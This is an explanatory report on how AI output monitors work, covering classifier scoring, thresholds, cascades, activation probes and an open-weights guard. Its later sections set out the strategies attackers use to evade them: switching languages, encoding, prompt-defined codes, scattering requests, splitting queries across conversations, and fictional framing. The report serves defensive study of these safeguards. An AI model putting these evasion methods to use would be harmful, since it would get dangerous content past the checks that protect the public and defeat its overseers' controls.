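# How adversaries evade AI output monitors, and what evasion data from human users can and cannot reveal

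## What is an output monitor, and when has it been evaded?

An output monitor is an automated system that reads what an AI model writes and can flag the text, block it or stop it partway. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not work reliably, because people find jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get a model or its safeguards to allow what they should refuse. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, therefore place monitors between the model and its user to catch harmful output. Much of the published work concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and, more recently, with cyberattacks.

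Some users try to get past the monitor too. Developers record these attempts, pay people to produce more, and replay them against new monitors. How much the records reveal about a monitor's strength depends on where in the system each attempt failed and who made it.

### One request through a deployed system

Claude Fable 5, which the AI developer Anthropic released in June 2026, is one example. Before the model answers a user's prompt, a classifier (a smaller trained model that sorts text into categories) checks what the model is about to read. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, these checks run on every request and also cover files, search results and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. If the input passes, the model starts to answer, and checking continues as it writes.

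A block can therefore come before any output or partway through the answer. By default, the system then sends the request to a less capable model and shows the user a notice. Programmers who use the model's API get a normal response with the stop reason "refusal" and a field naming the policy area, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*.

An input classifier scores the prompt before the model answers, while an output classifier scores the model's own text for harmfulness. An output monitor consists of the output classifier and the machinery that acts on its score. That machinery can fail even when the classifier works. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a case from tests at Anthropic in which an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (word fragments) after the output classifier had correctly flagged the text as harmful.

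Midstream blocking has a related weakness, since the user has already received the output that preceded the block. Anthropic tells programmers to discard this partial output, but an attacker has no reason to do so.

### Score, threshold and two kinds of error

An output classifier produces a numerical score. Sharma and colleagues designed one that estimates, at every token, how likely the complete output is to be harmful. The operator picks a threshold, and the system stops the text as soon as the score exceeds it.

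Any threshold produces two kinds of error. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that the monitor flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful exchanges that it misses. Lowering a given classifier's threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Even a small false-positive rate matters because nearly all traffic is harmless. A hypothetical service with ten million harmless exchanges a day would block 100,000 of them at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 10,000 at 0.1%.

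Operators usually limit false positives first and accept whatever false-negative rate results. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of input and output thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreak attempts while false positives stayed under fixed limits. One limit allowed at most a 0.5% increase on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In the successor study, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) likewise set most of their thresholds to produce a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat.

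Working in this order makes practical sense because harmless traffic is plentiful and fairly stable, so an operator can measure false positives on a sample of it. An operator can't sample harmful exchanges in the same way, because attackers choose what to send and change it when it stops working. A false-negative rate is always measured on a particular set of attacks, and it means little without a description of that set.

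Operators vary widely in how many harmless refusals they will tolerate. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues gave to human testers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is too much for any commercial service. A later version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system alongside live traffic in December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of requests.

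With Fable 5, the company took the opposite approach. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a boundary that deliberately blocks many probably benign requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. The model launched with almost all biology queries blocked. An update in August cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The reduction came from rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it, which can lower both error rates at once, whereas moving the threshold lowers one by raising the other.

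### Three events that make an evasion

Evasion means that usable harmful output reaches the user without the monitor stopping it. For that to happen, the model has to comply, meaning that the prompt gets past any input check and the model writes the harmful content. The monitor has to miss that content. And what arrives must still be of use to the person who wanted it. The probability that an attempt succeeds is the product:

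P(evasion) = P(complies) × P(missed, given compliance) × P(usable, given both)

Suppose the model complies with half of all attempts, the monitor misses a tenth of the resulting outputs, and 40% of the missed outputs are usable. Then P(evasion) = 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.02, or 2%. With these invented numbers, the model would comply with 500 of 1,000 attempts. The monitor would stop 450 of the resulting outputs and miss 50, of which 20 would be usable.

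The monitor missed 10% of the harmful outputs it had the chance to stop, though an analyst who saw only the final count might call it 98% effective. If somebody found a more persuasive prompt and the model began to comply every time, the attack success rate (the share of attempts judged to have obtained the harmful output) would double to 4% with no change in the monitor.

The conditions in the formula matter because raising one factor can lower another. An attacker who has the model disguise its answer makes a miss more likely but usually makes the answer worse. If the disguise raised the chance of a miss from 0.1 to 0.4 and cut the chance of a usable answer from 0.4 to 0.1, the attacker would gain nothing.

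Cunningham and colleagues measured how much the disguises used in two attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly without the attacks, 49% under one of them and 32.3% under the other. Blind guessing would score 25%. Exam questions are only a stand-in for harmful tasks. The gap between the two attacks is the more worrying part of the result, because it shows that some disguises reduce accuracy much less than others, and an attacker can look for those.

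Both Anthropic studies measure whether an answer is "usable" with rubric grading, which counts how many listed items of harmful information the answer contains. They then compare that score with the score of a model without safeguards. The results depend heavily on the threshold. Sharma and colleagues set their testers ten questions, and nine of the submitted reports answered more than six of them with at least half the unguarded model's detail. When the researchers required the same detail as the unguarded model, no report answered more than five. A real attacker has no rubric and, as Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post accompanying the research, points out, could judge the instructions only by trying to follow them.

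### What a failed attempt leaves in the log

A real log would rarely sort the 980 failures in the invented example so neatly. When the input classifier fires, the model writes nothing, so nobody learns whether it would have complied. When the output classifier fires midstream, the log contains only a fragment, and the quality of the rest is a guess. A refusal written by the model can look like any other completed answer, and so can a compliant but technically wrong answer. The policy field in the interface's response identifies the kind of content that triggered a classifier's block, but it doesn't help explain attempts that failed for other reasons.

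Many attempts to obtain harmful information can fail even without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues ran a random 10% sample of the queries from their testing programme against several configurations. Against a model with no refusal training and no classifiers, only about 16% obtained the harmful information at half detail. The researchers suspect that participants, trying to get past the safeguards, had altered their questions until they no longer asked for the harmful information. Refusal training brought the success rate down to about 14%, an input classifier to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%. Quoting only the last figure would credit the classifiers with many failures they did not cause.

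Errors also occur in the opposite direction. In their tests on stored attempts, Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as stopped if the classifier fires at any point in the answer, and they acknowledge that this may understate the attack success rate. An attack would count as stopped even if the classifier fired only in the last sentence of a complete set of instructions, when it is too late to withhold them.

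### From one answer to a whole domain

The formula describes a single request, but serious misuse usually requires many. Developers therefore worry most about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most harmful requests in a domain.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate the point with a scientific process that has many sequential steps, where the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each. If the steps were independent, the attacker would get detailed answers for every step of a ten-step process only about 0.6% of the time (0.6 to the tenth power). With a universal jailbreak, the steps are not independent, because a strategy that works on one step tends to work on the rest.

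Anthropic places two milder classes below it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour. A minor jailbreak reaches only the safety margin, which is content the monitor was set to block even though it is very unlikely to be harmful. Under the definition above, that is a miss but not an evasion. Anthropic put a bypass reported by Amazon researchers in the minor class, reasoning that less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities. The company was judging its own product, and the US government had imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning of the report, so the classification can matter a lot.

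### Spammers and other adversaries

Research on people who write to defeat a classifier began with email spam, well before chatbots. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spam filtering as a game between a classifier that tries to label messages correctly and an adversary who alters spam to get it through. Each alteration has a cost, and getting through has a fixed value. The adversary's best move is to find the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the message under the filter's threshold, and to make them only if they cost less than success is worth. A spammer will not edit an email so heavily that it stops selling the product, which is an early form of the requirement that output stay usable. The game has no counterpart to compliance, because a spammer, unlike a jailbreaker, does not have to get a model to write the message.

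Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the adversary knows the filter completely. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) called this unrealistic and let the attacker learn by experiment. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, then submits variations to see which pass. The attacker doesn't need a complete map of the filter, only a message that passes with little change, where each change counts by how much it matters to the attacker. For linear classifiers, which add up weighted features of a message, they proved that an attacker can get close to the minimum change with a manageable number of queries (one that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem). With yes-or-no features, the guarantee is looser, and the total change is at most twice the minimum, provided that all changes matter equally.

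Operators of language models face the same problem, since attackers can learn from every visible block what the monitor detects. Anthropic conceded that "visible safeguards can be probed" and so have to be robust, in a statement from its developer account that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog. The company now charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, and says it does so to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

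Adversaries also differ in how many queries they make, how much feedback they get and how much effort they spend. A casual adversary makes a few attempts, perhaps with a trick found online, and gives up. Some harmless users look like casual adversaries. Anthropic's help page advises users to edit a blocked message and try again, so a harmless user who follows this advice leaves the same record of a blocked message, a rewording and a delivered response as someone probing the monitor.

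Human red-teamers are paid or volunteer testers whom a developer authorises to expose the system's weaknesses by trying to defeat it. They persist for longer and often know more. Sharma and colleagues described the system's architecture to their red-teamers and offered up to $15,000 for a successful report. An automated optimiser is a program that generates attempts, measures how well each one works and keeps the changes that help, for as many rounds as its budget and access allow.

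An adaptive attacker is a person or program that changes the attack in response to the particular defence and spends effort optimising it. Skilled people do this routinely. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week and left the classifiers unchanged. None of the 339 participants passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four did so in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants had had time to learn the system by then, but Anthropic had also announced cash prizes on the third day, so greater effort may explain part of the late success.

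Human attackers can also use automated tools. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for one two-stage version of the system. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find some, using automated tools and substantial effort.

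## How does an output classifier decide, and how have designs changed to resist evasion?

An output classifier has to judge an answer that the model is still writing. If it waits for the last word, the user has already read the text, unless the operator holds back the whole answer instead of streaming it (showing text as the model produces it). If it decides too early, it stops harmless answers that begin like harmful ones. The designs published in 2025 and 2026 differ in how they handle this timing problem, whether the classifier sees the prompt, and how much computation it needs.

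### From written rules to training data

The classifiers that Sharma and colleagues introduced in January 2025 start from a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to restrict and to permit. In the chemical weapons version, the restricted categories include buying controlled chemicals and scaling up their production. The permitted categories include high-school chemistry, everyday subjects such as gardening, and even unrelated harms such as making a fake ID, because this classifier only has to detect content related to chemical weapons.

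Adding training data generated from the permitted list improved robustness by more than 40%. A classifier that confuses ordinary chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a higher threshold to keep false positives under a limit, so it misses more attacks.

A "helpful-only" model, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse, turns the rules into examples by writing queries for each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out accidental refusals. The researchers then vary the examples without changing their meaning by translating and paraphrasing them, altering the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and applying known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once. When testers expose a gap, the developer can edit the rules and generate new data without collecting examples by hand.

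More variation, more data and larger classifiers generally improved robustness. The researchers also had a model invent new attacks from descriptions of known ones. They used these attacks in the prototype but left them out of the later chemical-weapons version, because the supposedly benign examples from this process were too close to the restricted categories, which made the labels unreliable.

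### Scoring an unfinished answer

Both classifiers are fine-tuned language models. The input classifier reads the whole prompt and gives its verdict as the next word it predicts. The output classifier has an extra component, a value head, that converts the model's internal state at each token into a score. This suits streaming because the classifier can reuse its earlier computation as each new token arrives. In the researchers' comparison, the next-word format was more accurate for both inputs and outputs, but they kept the value head for outputs because it made streaming simpler.

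Each training answer has a single label, y, which is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. The classifier must nevertheless produce an estimate pₜ after every token t. For an answer of T tokens, the training loss (the quantity that training tries to minimise) is:

L = λ · L(next token) + Σ BCE(y, pₜ), summed over t = 1, …, T

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, equals −log pₜ for a harmful answer and −log(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one, so a confident mistake adds much more to the loss than a hesitant one. Because the sum includes every partial version of the answer, training pushes the classifier to predict from the opening words whether the whole answer will be harmful. L(next token) is the ordinary language-model loss for predicting the text itself. It acts as regularisation, discouraging the classifier from fitting quirks of its training examples, and λ sets its weight.

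The simplest choice for pₜ is the value head's score at token t, but Sharma and colleagues found that the running maximum, the highest score so far, works better. A streaming system can't reverse a decision to stop, so one score above the threshold determines the outcome, however harmless the later tokens look.

Suppose a classifier gives the four tokens of a harmless answer scores of 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. If each token is scored separately, only the second score is badly wrong, and the cross-entropy terms add up to about 2.6. With the running maximum, the scores become 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, and the total rises to about 7.0. The penalty for a false alarm therefore grows with the amount of text the alarm would have cut off.

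The running maximum also makes training less stable, because only the highest-scoring token receives a correction. The researchers therefore start with the plain token scores and shift gradually to the running maximum, finishing the shift three-quarters of the way through training.

To find out whether the classifier stops answers early enough, researchers examined 10,000 outputs from jailbreak attempts, of which the full system blocked 96.7%. Where only the output classifier had intervened, they cut the answer at the token where its score first crossed the threshold and had a language model judge the text up to that point. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of attempts, the user would already have received harmful content. That share is small, but its accuracy depends on the judging model recognising partial instructions as harmful.

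### How much each layer contributed

The sampled red-team queries give a rough idea of what each of Sharma and colleagues' safeguards contributed. Refusal training cut the attack success rate from about 16% to 14%, removing about an eighth of the successes. The input classifier then cut the rate to 2%, removing 86% of those left, and the output classifier cut it to 0.5%, removing three-quarters of the remainder.

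These shares depend on the order in which the researchers added the layers. An output classifier alone might have caught many of the attacks credited to the input classifier, but the researchers describe no such configuration.

The low starting rate of 16%, which probably reflects the testers' altered questions, is a bigger problem. In a separate test from the same study, the researchers generated jailbreak attempts automatically and discarded any that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. Of the remaining attempts, 86% succeeded against a model with refusal training but no classifiers, and less than 5% succeeded when classifiers were added. The two tests also used different classifiers and grading rules, but the filtering alone guarantees a higher starting rate in the second.

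Another limitation of the 0.5% result is that it comes from the prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. An improved version let through even fewer attacks from the same sample and had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. However, the testers had not been attacking that version, and Sharma and colleagues caution that its result may not be fully representative. They also acknowledge that general knowledge is hard to distinguish from information someone could act on when grading with a rubric.

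The chemical-weapons version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but it added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. Many of its false alarms were on chemistry questions. It flagged 1.5% of those in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 26% of those in the harder GPQA. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the smaller ones were not capable enough at chemistry.

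### Judging the answer together with its prompt

The 2025 output classifier checked only the model's answer, not the prompt. An attacker could exploit this by having the model write text whose meaning depended on the prompt, for instance by telling it to replace sensitive words with innocent ones. Sharma and colleagues had partly anticipated this and trained the input classifier to block prompts that set up coded communication. In further testing, Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could also get past the input classifier by scattering a request through a long, otherwise harmless prompt for the model to reassemble.

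Their remedy, published in January 2026, was an exchange classifier, which scores the output together with the prompt that produced it. It first checks the prompt alone, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes. Substituted words are easier to recognise when the classifier can also see the text that defines them. A request split into scattered pieces often becomes detectable once the model starts putting them together. The change required no new training method, because the existing input classifier worked well in the new role.

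Red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities about half as often per query as in the earlier system. The two systems guarded different Claude models, which makes the comparison less clean, though the researchers doubt that this mattered much. But a larger classifier now had to read every answer, and the safeguards needed about 50% more computation than before.

### A cheap first stage

Nearly all traffic is harmless, so running a compute-heavy classifier on all of it is wasteful. A cascade first screens every exchange with a classifier that uses less compute, then sends suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier, which decides whether to block them.

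A flag from the first stage does not trigger a refusal, so the operator can tolerate many false alarms there. Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks in their internal red-teaming collections. At that threshold, about 10% of ordinary traffic went on to the second stage.

In a cascade, the second stage can't catch harmful exchanges that the first stage misses, because it never examines what the first stage lets through. Suppose the first stage misses 3% of harmful exchanges and the second misses 10% of those it receives. The cascade then misses 3% + 97% × 10%, or 12.7%, and it would still miss 3% if the second stage were perfect.

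The new system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. An updated, more efficient second-stage model accounted for a factor of 3, and the cascade itself for the remaining factor of about 1.8. The first-stage model was a third the size of the second, but it used about 77% of the compute because it ran on all traffic. Any further large saving therefore required replacing the first-stage model.

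### Reading the model's internal activations

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the model uses to predict the next token. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers instead of the text. Because the guarded model computes them anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues using Google's open Gemma 3 models, a probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier the size of the 4-billion-parameter version needs about 8 billion.

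At each token, their probe multiplies the activations from all layers by learned weights and adds a constant. A positive result points towards harm. These raw scores can spike on a single word, and with streaming, one spike is enough to block a harmless answer. To prevent this, the researchers average the raw scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens during training, which gives a smoothed score sₜ. In operation they use an exponential moving average, in which older tokens gradually lose influence, because it requires storing only one number.

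Their second change concerns the loss:

L = Σ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(sₜ)), with wₜ = exp(sₜ/τ) / Σ exp(sₖ/τ)

Here σ converts the smoothed score into a probability, and the sum in the denominator runs over all scored positions k, so the weights wₜ add up to 1. The temperature τ determines how strongly the loss concentrates on high-scoring positions. The researchers used τ = 1, which gives a position with a score of 3 about 400 times the weight of one with a score of −3.

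The weighting deals with harmful answers that have harmless openings. For example, two answers might share a first paragraph, but only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. A loss that treats all positions equally pushes the probe towards a 50% estimate for the shared paragraph, because the same text appears under both labels. With the weighting, low-scoring positions barely affect the loss, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless in both answers. If the probe confidently flags a position in the harmless answer, that position gets a large weight and a heavy penalty.

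Cunningham and colleagues tested these choices on about 7,000 stored exchanges from red-teamers whose work had not been used to train the classifiers. Smoothing and weighting together worked better than either alone, and better than the 2025 classifier's gradual shift to a running maximum. The best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. It outperformed the smaller of two text classifiers and nearly matched the larger at the same refusal rate on WildChat, but it flagged benign scientific requests more often.

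The probe was most useful in combination with a text classifier. Averaging its score with the larger text classifier's stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than averaging the scores of the two text classifiers. The text classifiers tended to rank attacks by suspiciousness in a similar order, while the probe's ranking agreed less with theirs. Classifiers that agree less are more likely to catch each other's misses. If two classifiers each miss 10% of attacks, 10% escape both when they miss the same ones, but only 1% would if their misses were independent.

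The classifiers made different errors despite similar training data, probably because they use different inputs. A text classifier derives meaning from the words, while a probe uses the internal state of the model writing them. The researchers infer that the probe picks up complementary signals but do not identify them.

### What the combined system costs

In the final system, a probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier. The decision then depends on a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%). The earlier cascade ran a one-third-size model on all traffic and the full-size one on a tenth of it, which took about 43% of the compute needed to run the full-size classifier on everything. The probe system uses little compute beyond running the full-size classifier on 5.5% of traffic, which accounts for the roughly eightfold saving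 over the cascade that the researchers report.

| System tested by Cunningham and colleagues | Relative computation | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe with text classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Computation fell sharply, but the final system refused slightly more traffic than the two designs before it. But red-teamers also found the fewest serious vulnerabilities per query in the final system.

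Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a post for a general audience, reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% for the original system in the 2025 study to 0.05%. Compared with the 0.073% for a rebuilt version of the older design, the drop is only about a third. This smaller drop is the better guide to what the new architecture achieved, because the same team built both the new system and the rebuilt version to cover the same broad field of weapons. The post puts the total added computation at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0.

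Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, since an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. The red-teaming does not show whether probes alone are harder to fool, because the attackers faced a probe and a text classifier together.

### Probes at Google and topic filters at OpenAI

Evidence from Google DeepMind is less favourable to probes used alone. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes Google deployed with Gemini. The study covers only prompts and leaves outputs for later work, but both raise the question of how to combine the scores of many tokens into one decision.

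Averaging fails badly on long texts because a few suspicious tokens hardly move the average. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks in which a harmful request accompanied a very large amount of harmless code. Taking the maximum solves this, but any harmless token can then cause a false alarm. One probe that used maxima missed only 0.4% of the long attacks but flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts.

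The researchers' preferred design is a compromise between the two. It computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and takes the highest. After training only on short texts, this probe missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts. Training an ordinary attention probe (one that learns which tokens to weight most) on long texts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

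Deliberately disguised requests were much harder to catch. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each attack as a narrative that concealed its purpose, and checked that the answers were still harmful. Their preferred probe missed 42% of these requests, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the text, missed 21%. Access to activations therefore does not guarantee robustness, but this result does not refute the claim that probes are harder to fool, because the domain and the probe design differ from Anthropic's.

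Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade, but theirs uses the probe's score alone when it is very low or very high and sends only the cases in between to a language model. Anthropic's system escalates every exchange that scores above a single threshold. With about 8% of cases going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kramár and colleagues' cascade had a lower measured error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. It cost roughly a fiftieth as much as Flash alone.

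Cunningham and colleagues report that OpenAI also uses a cascade, citing the system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 (safety reports that accompany a release). The fast first stage identifies the topic, such as biology, and only content on a high-risk topic triggers the second stage, which takes more compute. Recognising a topic should be easier than recognising a jailbreak, but a disguise that hides the topic could keep an exchange from reaching the second stage.

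OpenAI's GPT-5 system card also describes "safe-completions", a way of training the model, not the monitor, that focuses on whether the answer is safe rather than on classifying the user's intent. If it works, the model produces less harmful text for the monitor to catch.

### An open-weights guard

Anthropic has not released the weights of its classifiers, so outsiders cannot run or inspect them. Anyone can download the weights of HaloGuard 2.0, an alternative from the company Astroware AI. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) describes a classifier with 0.8 billion parameters, built on the open language model Qwen3.5-0.8B. The developers call the classifier an output guard, but it reads the prompt as context while scoring each token of the answer, so this report counts it as an exchange classifier.

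HaloGuard stops an answer when the estimated probability of harm reaches 0.975 at one token or 0.70 at two tokens in a row. The first condition catches very short harmful answers, and the second catches answers that become harmful more gradually. On one Nvidia H100 chip handling 64 answers at once, HaloGuard takes 0.37 milliseconds per token for each answer.

Anthropic's training losses use one label for an entire answer or exchange. HaloGuard's training data also marks the onset, the point where harmful content begins. Tokens before the onset count as safe, and tokens after it count as unsafe. In answers that turn harmful partway through, tokens near the onset get extra weight.

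This labelling had little effect at first, because nearly 98% of the harmful answers in the first training set were harmful from the first token, so the guard could do well by judging the prompt and ignoring the answer. Lenin and colleagues exposed this shortcut with 332 pairs of answers, each with a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt. The guard flagged only the unsafe answer in 13.9% of pairs, both answers in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. On the unsafe answers, its median first flag came 40 tokens before the harmful content began. Access to the prompt helps a classifier decode a disguised answer, but it also makes this shortcut possible.

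The developers then trained a copy of the guard on 106,043 corrective answers, with safe and unsafe versions sharing a prompt, and averaged the weights of the old and new models. False positives on six English benchmarks fell by 38%, but averaging undid some of the improvement in timing. In an earlier round of the same procedure, the retrained copy caught 72.6% of harm that began partway through an answer, and the averaged model caught 47.6%.

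Across 12,347 responses from the six benchmarks, the released English model had a false-positive rate of 14.3% and a false-negative rate of 19.5%. It missed 30.1% of the harmful responses in WildGuardTest, which includes adversarial prompts. A separate multilingual model covers 17 languages and averaged 6.1% false positives and 7.5% false negatives on a different benchmark. Its false-negative rate ranged from 4.6% in English to 22.2% in Hindi.

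HaloGuard's false-positive rate of 14.3% is not directly comparable to Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05%. HaloGuard covers 29 harmful policy areas, and several of its benchmarks contain many safe answers to alarming prompts. Anthropic measured refusals on everyday traffic, using a classifier for one group of weapons.

Comparisons with other open guards are more informative. On F1, which combines precision and recall into a score out of 100, HaloGuard averaged 83.6 on the English benchmarks, compared with 80.9 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard and 68.9 for Meta's Llama Guard 4. Lenin and colleagues took the two competitors' scores from other reports. Both competitors classify finished answers, so they can't stop an answer while it is being generated without additional components.

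HaloGuard's lead is probably somewhat inflated. Its developers chose the two thresholds on the same benchmarks used to measure that lead, but choosing them on one half and testing on the other lowered the score only to 83.3. That check does not account for the corrective training data, which they designed partly around the guard's mistakes on all six benchmarks. They generated new examples and screened out near-copies of the test items, but the data still targeted the kinds of error that the benchmarks measure.

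## What kinds of strategy get past an output classifier, and can all of them be blocked?

A harmful answer gets past an output classifier when its text no longer has the features that the classifier learned to associate with harm. Attackers can remove these features in several ways, which they often combine. Most of these methods reduce the answer's accuracy or require extra effort or queries.

### Changing the surface of the answer

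A model can evade a filter that looks for particular words by writing the same content in another language or script, encoding it, or breaking up its words with unusual characters. A classifier built on a language model is harder to fool this way, since it can read many languages and common encodings. But it is often smaller than the model it guards and may not be able to interpret everything that model can write.

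*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) recommends combining normalisation, which converts text to a standard form before scoring, with a classifier that responds to meaning. Normalisation undoes only the changes that the developer expected. Training on translated and paraphrased answers, as Sharma and colleagues did, handles a wider range of changes because the classifier learns to recognise the same meaning in different forms. Cunningham and colleagues note that many disguised answers can be understood without the prompt, so a good output classifier can catch them on its own.

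Switching languages is probably the easiest way to evade an output classifier, because current models write many languages well and the user can translate the answer back. The multilingual version of HaloGuard, the open classifier from Lenin and colleagues, has an F1 score of 87.1 in English but only 73.9 in Thai and 64.2 in Hindi. HaloGuard misses far more harmful answers in Hindi than in English, and it also flags more harmless ones (12.8%, compared with 4.7% in English), so a badly placed threshold does not explain the Hindi result. Lowering the threshold for Hindi would reduce the misses but raise a false-positive rate that is already high. Better Hindi training data would probably help more.

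### Making the meaning depend on the prompt

An attacker can set up a code in the prompt and have the model answer in it. The output then reads as harmless prose, and normalisation can't recover what the words stand for because the key is in the prompt.

Having the model answer in code also creates risks for the attacker. The prompt has to define the code, which gives an input classifier something to detect. The model has to use the code consistently throughout a long technical answer, and the reader has to decode it. A non-expert may not notice if the model mixes up two code words.

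Exchange classifiers are the main defence, but they only work if they receive the definition. A developer therefore has to give the classifier earlier messages, uploaded files and anything stored in memory as well.

### How much accuracy a disguise costs

Disguising its output is extra work for a model, and the answer usually gets worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond under two attacks that scattered the request through the prompt and disguised the output. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other, even though it could reason through each problem first.

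The model kept about 49% of its normal advantage over the 25% accuracy expected from guessing under the milder attack, and 15% under the harsher one. The loss compounds when a task needs several correct answers. If five answers had to be right and the errors were independent, the undisguised model would succeed about 22% of the time, compared with 2.8% under the milder attack and 0.35% under the harsher one.

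Cunningham and colleagues worry about the gap between the two scores because attackers can look for the disguise that preserves the most of the model's advantage. The two attacks were of the same general type, yet one preserved more than three times as much of that advantage as the other, so the amount preserved seems to depend on the details of the attack. Testing only two attacks doesn't show the most that a third might preserve.

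Neither attack used a code that only the prompt could explain, so the researchers did not measure how much performance a model loses with that kind of disguise. They also tested only one model. A more capable model might lose less because it has more ability to spare for the disguise.

### Splitting the content into harmless pieces

An output classifier can still catch some kinds of splitting. An attacker might scatter a harmful request through a prompt for the model to put back together, or move a conversation gradually from harmless questions to a harmful one. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, argue that output filtering could greatly limit both approaches, because the attacker still needs the model to write something forbidden.

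An attacker is difficult to block when they ask harmless questions in separate conversations, or ask different models, and combine the answers. The classifier then receives each answer without the context that would make it suspicious. Even if it classified every answer correctly, with a false-negative rate of zero, the attacker would still get the harmful information.

Glukhov and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and chemistry that Llama Guard 3, an open classifier from Meta, flagged as unsafe. Two small open models tried to answer them with help from a larger model, while Llama Guard 3 filtered all of the larger model's inputs and outputs. In one condition, the small model asked related questions that looked innocent and drew its own conclusion from the answers. In the other, it used an established automated jailbreaking method.

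The researchers measured the information gained as:

leakage = p₁ · log(p₁ / p₀)

Here p₀ is the small model's confidence in the correct answer before the attack, and p₁ is its confidence afterwards. The logarithm measures the relative increase, and multiplying by p₁ gives more weight to an attacker who ends up confident. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but with natural logarithms the first counts as about 1.98 and the second as about 0.02.

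On the biology questions, innocent-looking questions leaked about twice as much as jailbreaking did (0.95 against 0.43 with one small model, and 0.59 against 0.28 with the other). They also drew fewer flags, with an average of 0.34 per attack of typically six exchanges with the first model, compared with 1.15 for jailbreaking. The chemistry results pointed the same way, but the difference in leakage was not statistically significant with one of the two small models.

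This test probably makes the attack look easier than it is. The small model had a list of possible answers, so a hint could be enough to identify the right one. A real attacker has no such list and has to know which questions to ask and how the answers fit together. Splitting mainly requires this knowledge and extra queries, although a second model can supply some of the knowledge.

The developer has to connect exchanges, for example by looking for patterns across an account's history, because scoring each exchange more accurately won't solve the problem. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list rate limits and abuse monitoring among the defences against ordinary users who attack through prompts, and anomaly detection among those against attackers who send many queries and learn from the replies. An attacker can respond by using several accounts or several companies' models, and no single company has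 access to all of that traffic.

### Recasting the request as harmless

An attacker can present a harmful request as fiction, teaching or defensive research. This works mainly on the model and the input classifier, because it changes the request's apparent purpose. It also makes harmful output harder for the output classifier to detect if the classifier relies on tone or stated purpose, or if the framing changes how the model writes. Kramár and colleagues found that a probe tested on prompts missed 42% of attacks rewritten as narratives, which suggests that this effect can be large. However, the model may take the framing seriously and give an answer suited to a story or a lecture, with too little detail for the attacker to act on.

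The natural defence is to judge an answer by its content and ignore the reason given for it. Lenin and colleagues label their training answers this way. They count an answer to a request for arson techniques as safe if it explains how investigators examine fires, and an answer to an innocent question as unsafe if it contains dangerous instructions.

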